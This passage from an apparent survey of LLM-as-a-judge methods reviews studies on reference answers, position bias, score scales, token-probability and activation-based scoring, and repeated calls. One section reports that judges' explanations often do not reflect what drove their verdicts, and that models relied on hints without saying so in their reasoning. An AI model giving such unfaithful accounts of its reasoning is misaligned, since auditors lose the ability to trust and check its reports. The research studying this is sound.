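Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it could not answer, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. When a judge wrote its own reference, agreement rose on the questions it had got right but stayed the same or fell on the ones it had got wrong. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16 with its own reference and rose to 0.83 with the human one. The margins of error are near 0.09, so the fall is less certain than the rise. In the other format, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong was 0.16 with no reference, 0.13 with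 its own and 0.81 with the human one.

An overall average can hide this weakness, because a judge that answers most of a benchmark correctly will have a good average even if its verdicts on the hardest questions are nearly worthless. Those are usually the questions that separate the best models. The five judges are old, and newer ones can answer many more questions, but they are likely to have the same problem on the questions they still get wrong.

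The human-written references helped mainly because they were correct. They lost most of their advantage when compared with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. A team can therefore have a model draft the references and have its experts check them.

An incorrect reference can be worse than none. Judges rejected many correct answers when given deliberately wrong references, but reference answers to unrelated questions did not have this effect. A wrong reference also misleads every judge that receives it, so their errors become more alike, as they do when judges share reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. In one case, the reference had confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed this out and accepted the correct answer, even though its prompt stated that the reference was always right. That was lucky, but it also means that giving a judge a reference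 doesn't guarantee the judge will follow it.

The judges also accepted incorrect answers more often when they had written them. This gap was widest when a judge had no reference or had written its own, and a human reference narrowed it. A self-written reference can thus strengthen self-preference, since the judge compares its own answer with another answer it wrote.

Even with a correct reference answer, the judge has to decide whether two answers match. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 mathematics verdicts from each of three judges that had the correct answer. Gemma-2-27b was too lenient, with a false positive rate of 15%, while GPT-4o was too harsh, with a false negative rate of 10%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a false positive rate of 4%. All of these errors involved units of measurement, so a sentence in the prompt on how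 to treat missing or different units might have prevented many of them.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A worked example shows the judge an output and the verdict it should receive. Zheng and colleagues put three examples into GPT-4's prompt: one where the first answer was better, one where the second was better, and one tie. They tested GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers by GPT-3.5. It gave the same verdict whichever answer came first in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0% without examples.

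The researchers still left the examples out of their standard prompt. The longer prompt cost four times as much, and they warned that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. GPT-4 had also written the example verdicts, so the examples added no human judgment. Part of the gain in consistency may come from more ties, because a judge that calls a tie in both orders of the answers counts as consistent.

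When the judge gives scores, examples are meant to show it what each score means. A definition such as "3 means that the report omits a less serious weakness" can be read in different ways, and including a real report that scored 3 makes it less ambiguous. For the cloud-security task in the previous section, a developer could show the judge a report that finds the public payroll files but misses the disabled log, along with the report's score and the reason for that score.

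There is little recent evidence on how well this works. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, using the same rubric as the human raters and three calibration examples. For groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support the answer, GPT-5.4's average was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632. For correctness, the averages were 1.442 and 1.240. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes near misses less than large differences, was 0.400 for groundedness and only 0.144 for correctness.

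The examples did not make GPT-5.4 as strict as the human raters about correctness. They may still have helped, but the study did not test the judge without them. The judge also saw the passages the chatbot had retrieved, which are enough to check groundedness. But an answer can match those passages and still be wrong if the chatbot retrieved the wrong one. In that case a reference answer would probably help more than another example.

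Close averages can also be misleading. On groundedness, the two averages differ by only 0.035, yet the judge and the raters often disagreed on individual answers. A developer who adds scored examples should therefore compare the judge's scores with people's scores on individual outputs that are not among the examples.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge's explanation may not accurately describe what produced its verdict. In the earlier example about Japanese business etiquette, each of GPT-4's two explanations looks reasonable by itself, and the position bias is visible only when the two are compared.

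*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. A language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of each document, so neither should be clearly better. When two people checked 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared 1,000 pairs, first without labels and then with a label on each summary. One label attributed the first summary to a language model, and the other attributed the second to an older extractive method. The researchers also swapped the labels and, in another condition, replaced them with official-looking badges that carried no information.

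With the plain prompt, the judges never called a tie. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each one preferred the first summary.

| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
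| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The summaries did not change between conditions, so their quality cannot explain these shifts. The presence of labels seems to have affected the verdicts more than what the labels said. If the judges had favoured whichever summary was labelled "language model", swapping the labels should have reversed most verdicts, but all five judges still preferred the first summary.

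In another condition, the judges gave verdicts with swapped labels and then received the correct ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. This is odd for Mistral, which had always chosen the first summary under either set of labels. It may have changed its verdicts in response to being corrected, whatever the labels were.

The explanations changed too. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 30% to 55% of the plain-prompt explanations used language that matched the padding by presenting extra words as extra detail. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone had a similar effect on 48% to 67% of explanations. They also report that explanations changed greatly when labels appeared, even where the verdict stayed the same, with a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, that would mean a strongly negative similarity between two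 explanations of the same choice, which is hard to believe, so the other measures are better evidence.

The plain prompt, as printed, puts the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. A second prompt, which lists four criteria, uses the same order, although the paper describes it as a form of step-by-step reasoning. With this second prompt, the judges called ties on 71% to 84% of the pairs when they were unlabelled, but on 8% to 22% when the original labels were shown.

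A third prompt, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict. Without labels, the judges called ties on 82% to 94% of the pairs, and adding labels barely changed this. Replacing the swapped labels with the correct ones changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. The results don't show whether the method still finds the better of two unequal summaries, because a judge that always answered "tie" would show an even larger apparent improvement on such pairs. The study also covers only summaries and small models, and gives no confidence intervals.

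Larger models and longer reasoning may not solve the problem. Tapwal and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models, including reasoning models, relied on hints in a question without mentioning them in their stated reasoning. An explanation that agrees with the verdict is also weak evidence of how the judge reached it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, critiques matched verdicts better in seven of eight settings when the judge wrote them after the verdict, as one would expect if it wrote them to fit the verdict.

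Explanations can also influence the person checking them. When participants in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The participants found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may often have been right, but a persuasive explanation could have the same effect when it is wrong. Auditors should therefore record their own verdict before they read the judge's.

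Reading explanations is still useful for finding errors. An auditor can check whether a quotation appears in the text, whether a sum is correct, or whether a point described as missing is really absent from the answer. An explanation that passes these checks may still leave out what decided the verdict. To find out whether a label or an answer's position or length affected the verdict, the auditor has to change only that feature and run the judge again.

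## How the verdict is asked for and read out

Criteria, reference answers and reasoning affect a judge's conclusion. The recorded verdict also depends on the order of the answers, the scores the judge can choose from, and how a program converts the model's output into a number.

### Judging each pair in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to compare each pair twice and swap the answers the second time. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) does this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. An answer wins only if the judge chooses it in both orders, and every other outcome is a tie. For two answers X and Y, the rule works like this:

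| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | X wins |
| Y | Y | Y wins |
| X | Y | Tie (the judge chose the first position twice) |
| Y | X | Tie (the judge chose the second position twice) |
| X | Tie | Tie |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |

Rerunning the same prompt is no substitute for swapping the order of the answers, since Norman and colleagues found judges that were very stable across reruns but strongly biased by position. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs. Repeating the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge.

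The rule prevents a preference for one position from producing wins, but it doubles the number of calls and does not settle which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict. A recorded tie can mean that the judge rated the answers equal or that it gave conflicting verdicts, so it helps to count these cases separately.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct other biases and can expose one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part makes the worse answer look better on the surface. Averaging over the two orders lowered the judges' accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been hiding part of their preference for longer answers. Across eight benchmarks, however, averaging raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%.

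### How often verdicts flip

In *FrontierFinance* (2026), three judges compared 20,000 pairs of finance questions in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its choice on 11% of the pairs, Gemini 3 Flash on 14% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 21%. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals, found inconsistent verdicts on 7.5% to 29.4% of pairs for ten judges and on 55% for GPT-4o. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges were inconsistent on an average of 31.4% of pairs when the answers contained advertising, and the lowest rate was 24.4%.

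Newer models also give inconsistent verdicts. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro did so on 12% to 46% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question asked. Those experiments were small and allowed ties, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent.

Most flips happen on close calls. In *FrontierFinance*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 27% of its least confident choices and 2% of its most confident ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise found position bias mainly on pairs that human raters had scored almost the same. A flip is also a sign that the judge is close to guessing. Shaik and colleagues tested four judges on JudgeBench and found that they were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict was stable, but on only 47% to 51% of those where it flipped. Recording a flip as a tie therefore loses little information.

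### Prompt layout and the option of a tie

The position a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, each cut to about the same fraction of its article's length. When the judges had to choose a winner, their choice flipped on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

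When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of the pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the article came after them, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Position bias measured with one prompt layout may therefore not hold for another.

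Letting the judge call a tie raised the total share of inconsistent verdicts in six of the eight combinations. GPT-5-mini reversed its choice less often, but it also called many pairs equal in one order and not in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%, so merely mentioning the option changed its choices.

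Zarei and colleagues got the most consistent verdicts when the judge analysed the summaries before comparing them, judged four criteria separately, and could call a tie. Inconsistency was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared the four criteria without the analysis or the option of a tie. That baseline was itself less consistent than asking for a single overall choice in seven of the eight combinations. With the analysis and the tie option, judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human labels, so the extra ties may be sound judgments or missed differences.

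### Score scales and ties

A yes/no verdict is enough when you only need to know whether an output passes, but it ranks outputs poorly because all those that pass get the same score. The chance that two randomly chosen outputs tie is the sum of the squared fractions of outputs that get each score. If a judge passes 80% of outputs, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs tie. If it uses a 1-to-5 scale and gives 10% of outputs a 3, 60% a 4 and 30% a 5, then 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 46% of pairs tie. A 1-to-10 scale reduces ties only if the judge uses the extra scores.

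LLM judges' scores often cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had already picked the better one and had 12 open models score each answer separately. On the 10-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

The finer scale still helped. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tied 42.5% of the pairs on the 5-point scale and 27.1% on the 10-point scale. The share of pairs it ordered the same way as GPT-4 rose from 50.1% to 61.2%, while the share it ordered the opposite way rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. The increase in agreement with GPT-4 was about 72% of the drop in ties.

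Separate scores can also contradict a direct comparison. A judge may give X a 4 and Y a 3, then prefer Y in a side-by-side comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this score-comparison inconsistency, and also counts pairs that tie under one method but not the other. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B was inconsistent on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%.

Their second kind, pairwise transitivity inconsistency, involves three or more outputs. A judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. It may also call X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, yet prefer X to Z. Wang and colleagues found that most violations involved ties. Their baseline used the order-swapping rule, which turns every flip into a tie, so the rule probably contributed to these violations.

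Not every violation of the second type is a mistake. If a tie means "too close to call", a judge may miss the small gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z but still detect the larger gap between X and Z. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that judges with more flips also had more transitivity violations, with a correlation of 0.93 across judges. Zarei and colleagues excluded close calls by checking only groups of three summaries in which every pair had a consistent winner. At most 1.7% of those groups contained a cycle, where the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

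### Scores read from token probabilities

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The written score is usually the most probable one, which discards the rest of the distribution. The expected score uses all of it:

S = Σ p(s) · s

Here p(s) is the probability of the score s. Two outputs can both receive a written 4 and still have different expected scores:

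| Output | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.2 |

For output A, the sum is 0.35 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.7. The judge leaned towards a 3 for A and towards a 5 for B, but rounding removed this difference.

The idea comes from *G-Eval*, the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues point out that in the original version, tokens other than scores can take up some of the probability, which lowers the expected score. If these tokens take 10% and the score 4 takes the rest, the output gets 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 instead of 4. Wang and colleagues' method, TrustJudge, rescales the probabilities of the scores to add up to 1. It also asks the judge for a score on a 100-point scale and converts the expected score back to the 5-point scale.

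For pairwise judging, TrustJudge runs the judge with the two answers shown in each order and adds up the probabilities, instead of comparing the two final verdicts. Suppose that when X comes first, the judge gives X a probability of 0.55, Y 0.40 and a tie 0.05. When Y comes first, it gives X 0.30, Y 0.65 and a tie 0.05. The ordinary rule records a tie, because the judge chose the first answer both times. The sums are 0.85 for X, 1.05 for Y and 0.10 for a tie, so TrustJudge chooses Y, which had the larger lead when it came first.

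The table gives the share of pairs on which scores and comparisons disagreed, and the share of five-answer sets that contained a transitivity violation.

| Judge | Disagreement: written scores | G-Eval method | TrustJudge | Violations: ordinary rule | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
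| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Most of the improvement in the first measure comes from G-Eval's idea, and TrustJudge adds only 0.4 to 1.6 points. The drop in transitivity violations is much larger, but a method that produces fewer ties will almost automatically have fewer of the violations that depend on ties.

Accuracy improved less than consistency. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference score than the score the judge wrote in 45% to 57% of cases, which is about even. In pairwise judging, the share of correct verdicts rose by 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 6.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. A tie counted as wrong whenever the reference verdict had a winner, so part of that gain comes from calling fewer ties.

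Expected scores can make a judge worse if its probabilities are unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues compared them with written scores on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties in the written scores at random. Using expected scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. When they asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, Qwen3 14B reached 78%. But most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded ratings less well.

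### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Ties are especially common between long records of AI agents' work, where two attempts can look equally plausible although only one succeeded. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use expected scores to choose between such attempts. Their prompt shows the judge a task and two attempts and asks for a score from 1 to 20 for each. The scale uses letters instead of numbers, which makes it possible to read a probability for every level. The final score also averages over several criteria and repeated calls:

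R = (1 / CK) · Σ p(s) · s

The sum runs over all C criteria, all K calls and all 20 scores. A program scales R to lie between 0 and 1 and converts the difference between two attempts into the probability that the first is better:

P(i better than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

Even the largest possible difference gives a probability of only 73%, so no single comparison has much effect on the result. The attempt with the highest average probability wins.

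To save calls, the method compares only some of the pairs. It first places the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. Any preference for one position therefore cancels out on average without a second call for each pair. The method then compares the leaders of this round with all the other attempts and with one another. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 20 + 3 × 17 + 3 = 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

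One case shows the benefits and drawbacks of expected scores. Two attempts to speed up a database query both succeeded, but only one included a proper check that the query's results were unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the pair 100 times.

| Score used | Correct attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

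Tossing a coin for each tie would have put the correct attempt ahead about 56 times, so the expected scores contained useful information. But they also put the wrong attempt ahead 23 or 31 times, which the written scores never did. Someone who can have a person review the ties may prefer the written scores.

On a larger sample from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, written scores tied on 26.7% of pairs, while expected scores never tied. Expected scores from a single call ranked the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time, about as often as the average of 16 written scores.

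Kwok and colleagues then used the full method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. The success rate rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, compared with 84.4% for a perfect judge. The full method combines expected scores with three criteria, eight repeated calls and the tournament, so these results don't show how much the expected scores contributed.

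Some leading commercial models do not provide token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for these models, but the results above come from a judge whose token probabilities are available.

### Judgments read from activations

Token probabilities come from the last step of the model's computation. Each layer of the network produces a set of numbers, called activations, which may hold information missing from the written verdict. To recover it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a judgment from the activations, without changing the judge. This requires access to the activations, which in practice means using a model with open weights.

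Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on human preference labels from the benchmark they tested on, using separate items for training and testing. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the probes were right 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the order-averaged verdicts. Much of this accuracy came from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

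Over all eight benchmarks, the probes averaged 72.1%, ten points more than the order-averaged verdicts. Nearly all of that gain came from benchmarks where length alone predicts the human label well. On JudgeBench, the probes reached 54.8% and the order-averaged verdicts 54.5%. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, probes gave no advantage. So a wrong verdict on a hard question usually doesn't mean that the model represents the right one internally.

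A probe also needs labels that suit its task. With 256 human labels, a simpler probe averaged 68.2% on four of the benchmarks, versus 61.7% for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. Probes trained on other judges and applied to a new judge without any labels for it gained eight points on LLMBar but lost one to three points on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

Girrbach and colleagues trained probes without human labels, using either answer pairs ranked by GPT-4 or pairs in which a strong model had written one answer and a weak model the other. The second method needs no ranking, but it assumes that the stronger model's answer is better. For Phi-4, the probes averaged 79% to 80% over the ten sets, about the same as its expected scores. For Qwen3 14B, whose expected scores were poor, they averaged 78%, which only matched the probability of "yes". Some individual results are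 hard to believe. These two models' probes scored 88% to 90% on JudgeBench, where Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no signal, and the different training data seem unlikely to explain the gap.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that middle and late layers compute a general judgment, which later parts of the network translate into a rating or a yes/no answer. To test this, they copied activations from a prompt that produced a top rating into a yes/no prompt that would normally produce a "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer in at least 99% of cases on three of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 97% of cases on one task but in no more than about 5% on the other four, so the separation between judgment and format is far from universal.

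The same researchers also read a rating from a single direction in the model's activations, without training on human labels. On small sets of preference data, this rating did better than the written one in four of five models. On restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, expected scores computed from token probabilities did better than the rating from activations.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses individual people's ratings to correct a judge's activations, so that its scores reflect the spread of human opinion as well as the average. Shaik and colleagues trained probes on activations from one call to predict whether the verdict would flip if the answers were swapped. The training labels are the judge's own verdicts in both orders, so they require no human work.

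In 62% to 85% of comparisons on JudgeBench, these probes assigned a higher risk to a pair that flips than to one that doesn't. They did about as well on MT-Bench without further training. A developer could use such a probe to run the second call only on risky pairs, though Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many calls this would save.

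## Repeating the same judge and averaging

A developer who cannot read a judge's token probabilities can estimate its expected score by sending it the same prompt several times and averaging the scores. If the judge writes 4 on six calls and 5 on two, the estimate is 4.25. When the judge writes an explanation before its score, each call also produces a new explanation, so the average includes variation between explanations that the probabilities from a single call miss.

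Asking the same judge repeatedly only helps if its replies differ. How much they differ depends largely on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, though in practice small differences between replies remain.

### What averaging removes

Suppose an output deserves the score t. On call number j the judge writes t + b + eⱼ, where b is the bias, meaning its systematic error on this output, and eⱼ is the random error of that call. The random errors are independent, average out to zero and have variance σ². The mean of k calls is then wrong by b + ē, where ē is the mean of the k random errors. Squaring this gives b² + 2bē + ē². The middle term is zero on average, and the average of ē² is σ²/k, so:

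expected squared error = b² + σ²/k

The table describes an example judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a bias of 0.5 points. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Calls (k) | b² | σ²/k | Expected squared error | Typical error | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 1.30 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 34% |
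| 8 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 78% |

Averaging eight calls cuts the typical error in half, but no number of calls will bring it below 0.5. The random error in the average equals the bias b when k = σ²/b², which is about six calls here. A developer can estimate σ by rerunning the judge, but needs correct scores to estimate b.

A judge's bias affects a ranking only if it favours one answer over another. Suppose two answers each get scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the better answer scores half a point higher on average. With one call per answer, the worse answer comes out ahead 38% of the time. Averaging eight calls per answer lowers that to 20%. But if the judge's bias gives the worse answer the higher average by half a point, averaging eight calls raises the error rate from 62% to 80%.

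Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can raise or lower a judge's accuracy. A judge that picks the right answer on 60% of calls is right 68% of the time by a majority of five, while one that picks it on 40% of calls drops to 32%. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a vote's accuracy depends on how often the calls split evenly and whether they lean towards the correct answer, so it can't be predicted only from how much the verdicts vary.

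### Eight calls on RewardBench 2

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) measured the gain on 1,753 cases, each with one correct answer among four. GPT-5.4, at temperature 1, gave each answer a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10. A case counted as correct only if the right answer's average score was higher than every other answer's. In some runs, the prompt also included a one-sentence criterion for the type of case. For mathematics, the criterion was to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

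| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call per answer (baseline) | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one call, with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls, with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls, with criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, one call | 52.3% | 0.1 |
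| GPT-5.4 nano, eight calls | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The criterion cost almost nothing and helped most in mathematics, where single-call accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. It helped on cases about following precise instructions only when Lail combined it with repetition. The small models gained most from repetition. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini with the criterion did as well as eight calls to the full model without it, at about a quarter of the price.

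Lail also put a scored example answer in the prompt to anchor the scale. An example of a bad answer raised single-call accuracy to 73.8% at 1.5 times the baseline cost, but with eight calls the gain was only 0.2 points (81.7% against 81.5%). GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself, so they gave it no outside information about what a 7 or an 8 should mean. The most elaborate setup, which added the example to the criterion and ran both the full and the mini model, reached 82.6% at 6.8 times the baseline cost, which is no better than the criterion and eight calls alone.

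Another method used the full model more on answers that seemed to need it. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer eight times, and the spread of its scores determined how many calls the full model made. But the spread was a weak sign of a mistake, since its correlation with correctness was only −0.13. With an average of two full-model calls per answer, this method reached 74.9%, while making two calls for every answer reached 77.3%. Blending the two models' scores looked better at first, at 83.2%, but fell to 80.2% on cases that Lail had not used to tune the blend. Those held-out tests had only about 340 cases, too few to show that either method is worse, but they give no reason to pay for either.

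### How much of the gain comes from ties

Lail's scoring rule counts every tie for first place as an error. GPT-5.4's scores produced such ties in 353 of 1,729 cases with one call and in 77 of 1,730 with eight. (Content filters blocked a few cases in each run.) The drop is unsurprising, since averages of eight scores are rarely equal. Subtracting the ties from the total errors gives the number of cases in which a wrong answer alone ranked first.

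| Outcome for GPT-5.4 | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer alone in first place | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie for first place | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer alone in first place | 7.9% | 14.0% |

So repetition increased the share of wrong choices as well as correct ones. Ties fell by about 16 percentage points. Roughly 10 of those points became correct choices and 6 became wrong ones. Here too, a team that has people review ties may prefer the method that produces more ties.

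A developer who has to pick an answer could break ties at random. If every tie were between the right answer and one wrong one, a random pick would be right half the time. Accuracy would then be 81.9% with one call and 83.7% with eight, a gain of 1.8 points instead of 9.8. If every tie involved all four answers, a random pick would be right a quarter of the time and the gain would be 5.8 points. The gain would stay at 9.8 points only if the right answer was never among those tied, which is implausible for a judge this good.

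These figures assume that the single-call and eight-call ties are of the same kind. The gain disappears in the least favourable case, where all the single-call ties are two-way ties that include the right answer and none of the eight-call ties includes it. The paper describes a tie in one place as a case where all the averages are equal, but the calculation follows its scoring rule, under which any tie for first place is an error.

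The benchmark's own rule is closer to the coin toss. Malik and colleagues give a judge half a point for a two-way tie that includes the right answer, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of published benchmark results, shows these fractions among its scores for individual cases. Lail's stricter rule is legitimate if a tie is useless to the developer, but it makes repetition look more valuable than the standard rule does.

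### Known categories and disabled reasoning

Lail chose each criterion using the benchmark's category label, so the prompt included a hint about the kind of flaw to look for, and a deployed judge may not have that hint. In the Focus category, for example, Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers by slightly rewriting the question, which produces off-topic replies, and the criterion was to check that the answer stays on topic. A judge for a single task can legitimately use such a criterion, but a general-purpose judge would first have to work out which one applies.

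Lail also switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which probably lowered accuracy throughout and may have changed how much repetition helped. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on instruction following, suggests that reasoning models still benefit from repetition. When GLM-4.6 checked individual constraints, the correlation between its ranking of the answers and the reference ranking was 0.422 with one call and 0.484 with a majority vote over five calls. Without reasoning, the correlation was 0.284, so reasoning helped more than the extra votes did. For Qwen3-32B, five votes on the same task raised the correlation only from 0.285 to 0.296.

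Lail works for Composo, which offers software for evaluating LLM applications against criteria written by the developer, so the company has an interest in the finding that criteria help. But Lail fixed the criteria before running the experiments, published the code and data, and reported the techniques that failed. The tie rule is a bigger reason for caution than Lail's affiliation.

### Errors that more calls leave in place

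In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of repeated scoring runs out. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems in random groups of four. The researchers counted how often a wrong solution outranked a correct one, then split this ranking error into a part that varied between repetitions and a part that persisted. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the varying part fell by 19% to 28%, while the persistent part changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, the persistent part made up 66% to 87% of the error, and the researchers estimated by extrapolation that its share would eventually reach 91% to 99%.

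In one of their examples, showing the judge other solutions usually corrected an error that repeated scoring did not. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The correct answer is 1/576, but many solutions assumed without justification that all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576. GPT-OSS-20B scored one such solution by itself 20 times and gave it a 10 in 19 of them. When it scored the same solution 20 times in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of them. In one of those groups, the judge questioned the assumption because another solution had the right answer.

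A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has the same difficulty. It used this grouped scoring to choose among eight attempts at each task in a version of Terminal-Bench. As it ran more rounds, its success rate levelled off about nine points below what perfect choices would have achieved.

Repeating calls can do little to improve accuracy when a judge is consistently strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models each score 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Random variation between repeats accounted for 7.8% of the variance in the scores, and differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points lower than the human graders on average, and its typical error with three calls was 243 points. Applying the formula with the study's average repeat variance shows that eight calls would reduce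 that error by less than one point. The human scores also contain errors, which more calls to the judge can't reduce.

Collecting one judge's verdicts on more questions has the same limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* looked at 23 pairs of systems between which people had a clear preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably reproduced the direction of that preference on 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to do so on eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna on 16, at every sample size tested.

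### When repetition is worth paying for

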